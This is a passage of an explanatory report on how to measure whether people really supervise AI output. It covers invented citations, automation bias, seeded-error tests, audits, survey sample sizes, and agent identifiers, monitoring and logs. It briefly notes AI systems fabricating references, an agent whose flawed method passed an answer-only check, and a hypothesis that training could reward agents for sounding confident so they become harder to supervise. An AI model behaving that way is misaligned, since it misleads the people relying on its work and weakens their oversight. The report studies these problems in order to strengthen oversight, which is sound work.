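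### Research papers and other reports

Published research leaves similar evidence, and rates are easier to calculate because researchers can count all the papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share containing an invented reference rose roughly tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. An invented reference in a journal suggests that the authors, reviewers and editors all failed to catch it. Invented references also appear in work by specialists in language models. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025.

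Counts of invented references depend heavily on the method. The *Lancet* audit identified 4,046 over about three years, while *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates nearly 147,000 for 2025 alone. The larger estimate covers more fields and includes papers posted online before peer review. Software also raises many false alarms, because a misspelt title can look like an invented one. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, a first search flagged 464 references, but manual checks confirmed only 30 as invented.

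Consultants' reports to governments also contain references, but there is no opposing side with a reason to check them. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after an academic noticed references to works that didn't exist. Governments also use AI to write their own reports. *Flatter Me*, from the newsletter misaligned bits, describes a Welsh government review, written partly with Microsoft's Copilot, of an industry body that the government then scrapped. The body's chair told the Welsh parliament that AI could not be relied on for such work. The use of Copilot doesn't show that officials failed to check the review, and a reader would have to find a factual error in it to argue that they did.

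Unchecked AI use is even harder to detect in company reports. Atkinson and O'Bryan mention informal analyses that looked for AI text in executives' prepared remarks to investors and in US companies' regulatory filings, and found little sign of it in the filings. But even if a detector flagged a whole annual report, an outsider couldn't tell whether anyone had checked it, because most of its figures come from the company's private accounts and can't be looked up in a public record.

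Clinical notes, insurance claims and credit decisions usually leave no public evidence of AI use or failed checking. The documents are private, and their errors often look plausible. For example, a 10-milligram dose of a blood thinner is normal for some patients, so a reader can tell that it is wrong for a particular patient only by checking that patient's record. A refused insurance claim may become public if the claimant appeals. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its decisions on complaints against insurers, but a ruling that an insurer should have paid may not mention that AI recommended the refusal.

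## How can one tell whether a human reviewer is really supervising?

If outsiders can't see the documents, evidence about checking has to come from the reviewer's own workplace. A manager can easily find out that someone approved each case, but it is much harder to tell whether that person would have noticed a serious mistake, because most of the time careful and careless reviewers both approve a recommendation that happens to be correct.

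### What a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, call oversight *nominal* if it has the appearance of supervision but lacks the conditions that would let someone act. *Effective* oversight of an AI agent, in their account, has four components:

- *knowledge* of what the system can do and how it tends to fail
- *observation* of what it is doing, including the steps between the request and the result
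- *control* over how it works, for example through limits on the data it may use
- *timely intervention* to stop or correct it before the damage spreads

A reviewer can't intervene usefully without knowing where the system tends to fail, seeing how it reached its recommendation, and being able to reject it. A claims employee with a button for rejecting recommendations can't use it well if he can't see how the system reached them and nobody has told him which kinds of claim it tends to get wrong. Passi and Singh think such buttons are common partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

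A complete record may be too long for a reviewer to use. In one study, five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

Checking only the answer can also mislead a reviewer. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers found the error only when they examined how the agent had worked.

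Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out similar conditions and add that the reviewer must be able to stay attentive and must want to reduce the risk. They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. However well the claims employee understood insurance, he would have no real control if his manager reversed every rejection he made.

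A manager can use these conditions to identify hopeless review arrangements without testing the reviewers. But a reviewer who seems to meet all of them may still miss errors.

### How readily people accept wrong advice

The best-studied reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

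Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The effect may be smaller in hospitals, because real systems make far fewer mistakes than this one and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

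People can also make mistakes because an AI system fails to flag a problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of *commission*, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of *omission*, in which someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of omission among ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 39 per cent with the AI and 71 per cent without it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

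Language models can mislead trained users too. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a model's suggestions on six cases. Some received its ordinary suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but completing such a course doesn't guarantee that someone will catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which is worrying if agents are producing longer and more complicated work.

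Results from real consultations are more encouraging. In the trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. So there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show how they would have responded if it had made a serious error.

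Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial of 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent on difficult cases, against 74 per cent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't establish why the doctors with access didn't score closer to GPT-4. A reviewer who often disagrees with an AI system is therefore not necessarily a good one.

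### Does supervising AI wear down the skills it needs?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than a person can follow and keeps asking for permission, so the person starts approving its requests out of habit. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice and gradually loses the knowledge she needs to judge it. She is then least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

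Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training could make the problem worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training will reward agents for sounding confident, and later versions will be even harder to supervise.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. The training problem remains a hypothesis, because much of the research they cite concerns AI or automation in general, and some of the evidence on agents consists of programmers' own accounts.

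The most direct evidence of skill loss is the colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell by about a fifth. It covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland in the three months before and after AI came into routine use. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share was 31.9 per cent before and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Neither change was statistically significant.

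The Norwegian result weakens the case for skill loss but doesn't refute it. Its margin of error is still consistent with a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. The study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and a trial that Sánchez describes found that AI mainly helped doctors detect small growths. If doctors had become worse at finding the smallest polyps, the Norwegian study would have missed it. Neither study tests the claim about agents directly, since these doctors were examining patients themselves with AI pointing things out.

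Employers can check their staff for skill loss by testing them without AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-built software, recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults a reviewer catches unaided. If the score fell year after year, the employer would have a warning before a serious fault got through.

### When review works

Human review can remove most errors in the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But missing information is harder to notice than a wrong word. If the draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing on the page looks odd, and the clinician has to remember that the patient mentioned it.

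In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. An employer that bought the software to save time may therefore be tempted to accept less careful checking.

### Time per case and workload

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest thing to record, and it reveals reviews as short as the claims employee's four seconds.

Average review time is less useful when reviews last a plausible length of time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline grades or on places where they expected the AI to be weak. The second group may have caught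 more errors, but the average time per answer would be the same for both groups.

Changes in review time are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to get longer when the work becomes more complex. Either could mean the reviewer is paying less attention, although people also speed up as they gain experience. If the insurer set a minimum time, the employee could leave each file open for longer.

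Workload, the number of cases each reviewer handles in a given period, shows whether careful review is possible. With 400 claims in a seven-hour day, the employee could spend 63 seconds on each. That may be too little for a complicated claim, but it is far more than four seconds, so his workload can't fully explain his haste.

Daily averages can hide hours in which reviewers perform poorly. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a four-month study of airport staff who inspected X-ray images for up to an hour at a time. They detected fewer threats the longer they worked, but only when they had to inspect many images per minute. An employer can also make the workload look lighter by listing reviewers who spend most of the week on other tasks.

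An AI system's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the second's, presumably because the second was better at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong.

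### Override and agreement rates

The override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects. It is cheap to calculate but ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer in the claims office overrides 2 per cent of recommendations, and every override corrects a real error. Two very different offices could produce that figure:

| For every 1,000 claims | Accurate AI, careful reviewer | Error-prone AI, careless reviewer |
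|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that get through | 0 | 180 |
| Expected catches if someone plants 100 errors | About 100 | About 10 |

A fall in the rate is ambiguous for the same reason. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the sensible rule that someone who never overrides a system known to make mistakes isn't reviewing, but even this rule needs many cases. If a system errs 2 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 cases in a row will contain no error.

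Override rates also miss errors of omission. If the system fails to flag a cancer, for example, the reviewer has no recommendation to override. Some overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. If managers set a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it by making trivial changes.

When AI drafts text, researchers often measure *edit distance*, roughly how many characters or words someone changed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors nearly always needed to edit AI-drafted replies to patients. The drafts were generally longer than replies that doctors wrote themselves, so a large edit might only shorten a wordy message. Correcting a dose from 10 milligrams to 5 could save a life, even though it changes very little text.

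If a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation before deciding, his agreement rate adds nothing to the override rate, because it is 100 per cent minus that rate. It is more useful if he records his own decision first. Suppose he agrees with the system on 88 per cent of claims when he decides first, and on 98 per cent of similar claims when he sees the recommendation first. The ten-point gap shows that the recommendation influences him, but not whether it improves his decisions. To find that out, someone would have to establish the right answer in the cases where he and the system disagreed.

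Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion also reduces its influence on the reviewer, but it takes longer because he has to assess each claim from scratch. He could avoid that work by entering "pay" every time. Comparing his decisions with the system's would also miss any error they both make.

### Planting errors

A *seeded-error test* directly measures how well reviewers catch mistakes, while the other figures give only indirect evidence. The tester inserts known mistakes into the work under review and counts how many the reviewers catch. If the insurer planted 100 wrong recommendations among its ordinary claims, the careful reviewer in the table would catch nearly all of them and the careless one about ten.

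Suppose a reviewer catches 60. His catch rate is then about 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 69 per cent, which excludes the catch rates of both offices in the table. The insurer can combine this with the override rate to estimate how many errors get through. If the reviewer correctly overrides 20 of every 1,000 real recommendations and catches 60 per cent of errors, the system must be making about 33 errors per 1,000, of which 13 get through. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, that number could be between about nine and 20.

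This calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. All the systems missed the same seven errors, which Litvak had created by removing information rather than inserting a mistake. He doesn't know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers. An insurer that planted only wrong totals might overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors, because a missing document is harder to notice than a wrong total.

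The tester must also count false alarms, because an employee who rejected every claim would catch all 100 errors. Buser explains that two people who are equally good at telling threats from harmless objects can have different catch rates if one is more willing to raise the alarm.

Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted errors to overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. If one real recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and the insurer plants 30 more wrong ones, its staff will see errors far more often. Greater alertness is good for claimants, but the staff's catch rate could fall again once the insurer stops planting errors.

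### What airports have learned

Airports have planted fake threats for years, using a technique called *threat image projection*. While a screener examines a passenger's bag, software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image.

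*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million tests in which fake threat images were shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who spotted more fake images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that performance on planted errors can predict performance on real ones, even if the planted errors aren't perfect copies. In earlier research, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

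Judging an individual takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. This held only when the images were hard enough, because scores bunch together when nearly everyone catches nearly everything. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job. By the formula they use, that would take about 170 images, and 0.9 would take nearly 390.

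The numbers would differ in other work, but they show roughly where the method is practical. If one item in 100 were a test, an employee who handled 400 claims a day would see 170 tests in about two months. A clinician who wrote 20 notes a day would need more than three years to see as many. A hospital could pool the results of 20 such clinicians and collect 100 tests in five weeks, but it would learn only about the clinic as a whole and little about any one clinician.

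Incentives can make the measure unreliable. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores, so screeners may learn to recognise flaws in the fake images instead of getting better at finding weapons.

### Could hospitals and law firms do the same?

A fake gun on a screen can't hurt anyone, but a wrong dose planted in a live medical record to test whether the clinician notices could reach the patient if the clinician missed it. The hospital could program its software to block the note before anyone acted on it, but that safeguard might fail. Planting errors in copies of old notes would avoid the danger, but the clinicians would then probably realise it was an exercise and read more carefully than usual.

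Pistillo and colleagues note that US rules require clinical laboratories to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. A radiology department could similarly test its radiologists by adding old scans to the day's list, including some with cancers that an AI system had missed. No current patient's treatment would depend on the answers, though the department would need to keep the test results out of real medical records and protect the earlier patients' privacy. If one scan in 100 were a test, reading the test scans would take about 1 per cent of the radiologists' reading time.

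A law firm shouldn't plant a false citation in a brief it is about to file, because a lawyer who missed it would mislead the court and harm the client. It could instead use a brief from a closed case, if client confidentiality allows. Someone with legal expertise would have to write errors that a competent lawyer might miss. If each error took 15 minutes to write, 100 would take 25 hours, not counting the time spent on review.

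Mitchell and colleagues favour planting errors to test reviewers, but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest that a missed error could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. An employer could also tell staff that tests take place without saying when, and publish results only for teams. These steps would be fairer to staff and give them less reason to game the test.

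### Rechecking a random sample

An employer can have an independent expert recheck a random sample of finished cases, much as Chan and colleagues propose for AI companies. This doesn't require planting errors, so every mistake the expert finds is a real one.

The main drawback is that serious errors may be rare. If 13 claims in 1,000 are wrong, an audit of 300 would find about four, and the 95 per cent interval for the error rate would run from roughly 0.5 to 3.4 per cent. If the expert found none in 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Detecting a modest change from one year to the next would therefore take thousands of cases.

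Auditors can miss errors too, especially if they see the AI's recommendation and a colleague's approval before they decide, so it is better to hide both at first. Auditors also need to look at how the system reached its result, or they would approve work like the fruit-fly analysis. Managers can distort an audit by choosing the sample themselves or by giving staff time to tidy the files.

An audit can also show whether a seeded-error test was realistic. In the claims example, the test implied that about 13 errors per 1,000 get past the reviewer. If the auditor found 180, the reviewer would be catching only one real error in ten, and the planted errors must have been much too easy to spot.

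Neither method can determine how many missed errors are acceptable. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how to set a threshold when time is the only thing lost. In its example, an AI reviewer checks financial drafts, a full check takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours. Checking every draft is then worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of them contain an error, because 27 minutes is 4.5 per cent of ten hours. To apply this calculation to wrong doses, a hospital would first have to decide how much of a clinician's time it is worth spending to prevent a serious injury.

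## Could existing data reveal a doubling, and what would close the gaps?

An insurer can plant errors to find out how well its own reviewers catch them. Anyone who wants to know whether poorly supervised AI use has doubled across a country has to rely on existing sources, such as usage records and surveys. In an illustration with invented numbers, many of these sources would barely change after a doubling, and if one did rise, a change in how the data were collected could explain it equally well.

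### A doubling in usage records

Suppose an AI company has a model read 250,000 usage records and flag those in which someone seems to be using AI for a high-stakes task without adequate oversight. Let p be the true share of such records and s the share of them that the classifier catches. Let f be its *false positive rate*, the share of all other records that it wrongly flags. The share it flags, m, is then

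m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If 0.5 per cent of the records are true cases, and the classifier catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it will flag 2.39 per cent of all records (0.8 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.0239).

| Situation | True share (p) | False positive rate (f) | Share flagged (m) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.39% | 17% |
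| Poorly supervised use doubles | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.78% | 29% |
| Only the classifier changes | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.79% | 14% |

The true share doubles, but the measured share rises by only about a sixth, from 2.39 to 2.78 per cent, because most of the flags are false alarms. With 250,000 records, the margin of error is about 0.06 percentage points, so this rise would be easy to detect. But a slightly less accurate classifier would produce almost exactly the same rise, and a bigger sample wouldn't help tell the two apart. The classifier could become less accurate when the company switches to a new model, or when people start to phrase their requests differently.

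A researcher who knew the classifier's error rates could work backwards to the true share:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

But small errors in f can greatly change the estimate. If the researcher knows only that f is between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent, a measured share of 2.39 per cent could mean a true share anywhere from 0.24 to 0.75 per cent. Estimating f that precisely would take about 19,000 records confirmed not to be poorly supervised, and the check would have to be repeated for each new classifier. The Stanford researchers who rated the stakes of Claude conversations tested their labels on ten conversations for each characteristic.

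Examining some of the flagged records would take less work. Of every 1,000 flags, about 167 would be correct at the starting point, 288 after a real doubling and 143 if only the classifier had changed, so reviewers could easily tell the two explanations apart. This assumes that the classifier still catches 80 per cent of true cases. If it caught only 40 per cent after the doubling, it would find no more true cases than before.

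The examiner would also have to know whether anyone had checked the AI system's work. Usage records often don't show this, so 80 per cent is a generous assumption.

If poorly supervised use doubled only because people used AI for twice as many tasks, the flagged share wouldn't change, and the growth would appear only in the company's traffic figures.

### A doubling in a survey

For a survey, the main problem is the number of people it needs. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, each wave of the survey needs about

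n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

respondents. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change that didn't happen to 5 per cent (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing one that did (the power). If the share of workers who pass on unchecked high-stakes AI output rises from 1 to 2 per cent, n is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, n is about 23,500.

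These numbers are much harder to reach for a single occupation. If an occupation makes up 2 per cent of the workforce, a general survey needs about 116,000 workers to include 2,300 of its members. Gallup's round of 23,717 employees would include about 470. Gallup could combine five quarterly rounds to reach 2,300, but it would need another five for comparison, so detecting a doubling would take two and a half years.

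The US Census Bureau's business survey is much larger, going to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). A response rate of 10 to 15 per cent produces 20,000 to 30,000 answers, which is roughly enough to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of firms, although the survey counts firms rather than decisions.

Sampling an occupation directly is more efficient. A medical board could get 2,300 answers by inviting about 15,000 licensed doctors from its register, if 15 per cent replied. But surveys also produce false positives. If a new wording led one more respondent in 100 to say yes by mistake, a rate of 1 per cent would appear to double to 2 per cent.

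### What each source contributes

| Source | Stakes | Delegation | Oversight | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' usage records | A model's estimate | Visible for each request | Only what happens inside the product | One company's customers | Weeks to months |
| Software development records | Seldom recorded | Labels, often missing | Named reviewer, tests and later faults | Software teams | Often days |
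| National surveys | Not asked | Whether people or firms use AI | Not asked | Broad | Weeks to months |
| UK financial regulators' survey | Importance to the firm | Degree of automation | How well firms understand their AI | Financial firms | Years between surveys |
| Government registers | A "high-impact" label or similar | Systems, not decisions | Usually a rule or an assurance | Mostly public bodies | A year or more |
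| Incident reports | Harm that occurred | Sometimes stated | Seldom stated | Cases that someone noticed and reported | Months to years |
| Public documents | Depends on the document | A detector's estimate | Invented citations and similar errors | Courts, journals and governments | Weeks to months |
| Employers' own tests and audits | Known | Known | Measured directly | One employer, seldom published | Days to months |

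No source measures q, the share of delegated tasks with adequate oversight, for a representative set of high-stakes tasks. Employers can measure it, but only for their own staff, and those that do are probably more careful than the rest. Even with better figures for the number of tasks and the share delegated, the formula for poorly supervised use would still rely on a guess for q.

### Linking records through governments

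Much of the other missing information exists, but different organisations hold it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments link records of which businesses build on AI models, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. It suggests they start by asking for a few specific figures, such as total usage, usage by industry, the purpose of requests and how far applications use tools.

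Suppose the maker of claims software reports that insurers used it for two million claims last year, and an ombudsman upholds 300 complaints about refusals that the software recommended. Together they give a rate of 150 upheld complaints per million claims, which neither the maker nor the ombudsman could calculate alone. For this to work, both would have to identify the software in the same way, and the ombudsman would have to know that the insurer had used it.

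Linking would therefore supply the denominator that incident reports lack. It would not reveal wrong refusals that nobody complained about, or whether the insurers' staff had read the files. A regulator could still use a sudden rise in the rate to decide which insurers to inspect first.

Governments can ask companies for such data or require them to provide it. Asking is quicker, but Stein and colleagues warn that the results may be biased because companies choose how much to share. They point to Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office compel businesses to provide data. Collecting the data is only the first step, since they write that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective action.

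Only parts of this plan exist. Governments survey businesses about AI use, and the EU has passed rules on monitoring and incident reporting. But the rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

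### Identifying agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to make the use of AI agents more visible: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It presents these as options for further study and doesn't call for governments to impose them immediately.

An *agent identifier* lets others know that they are dealing with an AI agent. For example, it could be a short line of data attached to an agent's payment request to a bank. Its designers have to decide which actions should carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or shows only that an agent was involved. It could also link to an *agent card*, which describes the agent's purpose, tools and test results, and the people responsible for it.

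Even the simplest version would be useful for statistics. Banks could count the payments that agents request and report the totals by industry, which would measure delegation without identifying anyone. Cards with more detail could separate high-stakes uses from others, but only if developers filled them in. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of similar documents for AI models as uneven, which is not an encouraging precedent.

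Identifiers would tell us little about oversight. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) uses the analogy of a visitor at the door, where an identity system shows who is knocking but not whether to let them in. Identifiers could also miss the AI system entirely. In the claims office, the AI system recommends payments, but the employee sends them by pressing "approve", so the bank would see 400 payments a day from a person and no sign of an agent.

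*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that an independent body issue autonomy certificates describing how an agent behaves. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operating the agent to merely observing it. If identifiers included the level, statisticians could see whether people were moving to more autonomous agents. But an agent certified as asking permission before every payment would keep its certificate even if its user approved every request without reading it.

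Work on identifiers has moved quickly this year, but mostly at the design stage:

- In February, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), that still asked how organisations might identify agents and what information an identifier needs. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative also planned listening sessions on what keeps different industries from adopting agents.
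- NIST has also written that agents need unique identifiers tied to the person or system operating them, and that many technology companies are building registries for this purpose.
- In August, a US intelligence official said that the government did not yet have a single system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).
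- In October, NIST followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).
- Identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* One session was specifically about tracing what agents do and on whose behalf.

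Companies can buy products that identify the AI agents on their own systems, but a national count would need identifiers that banks, hospitals and courts all recognise.

### Watching agents and keeping logs

In *real-time monitoring*, software examines an agent's actions as they happen and flags or stops anything suspicious. It doesn't have to store a record, so it is acceptable to some customers who refuse to let an AI company keep their data. Chan, Ezell and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. They suggest pausing an unusually large transaction until the company running the agent confirms that the user approved it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

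The insurer's software could apply a similar rule to people. If an employee tried to approve 400 claims at once, the software could hold the batch and alert a manager. That would interrupt the worst practice in the claims office, but the number of alerts would be a poor measure of it, because the number would fall if the insurer relaxed the rule or if the employee learned to approve claims in batches of 20.

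*Activity logs* are the most useful of the three for measuring oversight. A log could record when the employee opened and approved a claim, which documents he opened and what the AI system recommended, but not whether he read the documents or the recommendation.

Logs also have to be kept long enough, because harm from an agent may appear after it has stopped running. Chan, Ezell and colleagues therefore expect that some logs will have to be kept for a significant time after the agent stops. The EU's six-month minimum would be too short for the missed tumour that another hospital found 18 months after the scan, although a hospital could choose to keep its logs longer.

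All three methods work best when a company runs the agent for its users, because that company can already see the agent's inputs and outputs. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers could avoid them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help spot large deployments, which use a lot of computing power, but a small office running a model on its own computer would still go unnoticed.

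### Survey questions and confidential totals

Official surveys could provide a first national estimate of how often AI output is checked by asking workers about their last real case and what they compared the output with. The estimate would rest on self-reports but would include people whose employers keep no logs. The surveys already exist, so the extra cost would be modest, though agencies limit the number of questions because long surveys discourage people from responding.

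Brookings' *Counting AI* recommends asking which tasks people automate or do with AI's help, and using time-use surveys to record how long they spend on tasks with and without AI. If lawyers' time on document review halved after they started using AI, the field would be worth auditing, though the drop wouldn't prove carelessness. None of the Census Bureau's recent changes to its AI questions covers checking AI output.

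*Counting AI* also proposes a "Generative AI Intensity Index" based on data from AI companies. The companies already count the *tokens*, or small pieces of text, their models process. They would convert these counts to a common unit, add them up by industry and region, and send only the totals to the government. NIST would set the rules for counting. Statisticians could then see growth in AI use within months without requiring insurers to fill in forms.

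Existing usage studies each cover a single company, a problem the index would solve. Anthropic acknowledges that people may use agents built on other models quite differently from those in its own study. But token counts are a poor measure of the number of decisions. If a new model uses 5,000 tokens to assess a claim instead of 1,000, the index for insurance rises fivefold even if the number of claims stays the same. Token counts also don't reflect the stakes, since a 20-page marketing plan could use far more tokens than the refusal of a cancer treatment.

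The index is still a proposal. It would be more useful if AI companies also reported, for each industry, how many consequential actions their models took and how often a person approved one first. Anthropic has already estimated something similar for its own traffic. If the major companies used the same definitions, they could produce comparable figures every quarter, though the claims employee's approvals would still count as human involvement.

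### Random audits

Of the proposals here, only audits would directly fill the gap in the table. Each year, a regulator would randomly sample finished decisions in a few high-stakes fields, such as insurance claims, credit applications and clinical notes. Independent experts would recheck each decision, as in an employer's own audit.

The audit would be a manageable size. Suppose that 1.3 per cent of an industry's AI-assisted claims decisions contain a serious error that staff missed. Detecting a doubling to 2.6 per cent would take about 1,770 claims in each year, by the survey formula above. If an expert needs half an hour per claim, each year's sample would take about 885 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. The audit needs fewer cases than a general survey because it examines only relevant decisions, and it doesn't rely on people to assess their own diligence.

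If insurers also kept the AI system's recommendations, auditors could separate the system's mistakes from the reviewers' mistakes. Among the 1,770 claims, they might find 58 wrong recommendations, of which reviewers had corrected 35 and missed 23. Reviewers would have caught about 60 per cent of the errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 47 to 72 per cent. That estimate is too imprecise to show a small change from year to year, but it would show whether most reviewers resembled the clinician or the claims employee.

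Similar programmes already exist for other purposes. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, estimates its improper payments every year by having reviewers check the medical records behind a random sample of tens of thousands of claims. No regular national audit yet measures how well people supervise AI. Adding the AI system's recommendation to the files in an existing audit would probably be easier than starting a new audit.

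Audits are slow, and they work better for insurance claims than for legal strategy, because an insurance policy sets out what the insurer must pay. Auditing a few fields also doesn't reveal problems in others, so a regulator could miss one in, say, school admissions. Linked records and survey questions would help by suggesting which field to audit next.

### Privacy and the surveillance of workers

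Information about an agent is often information about its user. An agent that books someone's medical appointments and pays their bills leaves a log of their private life. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because their activity passes through a few companies. Governments or those companies could abuse this to spy on people. Employers could also use oversight logs to rank staff by speed, or to discipline a nurse who took too long over her notes.

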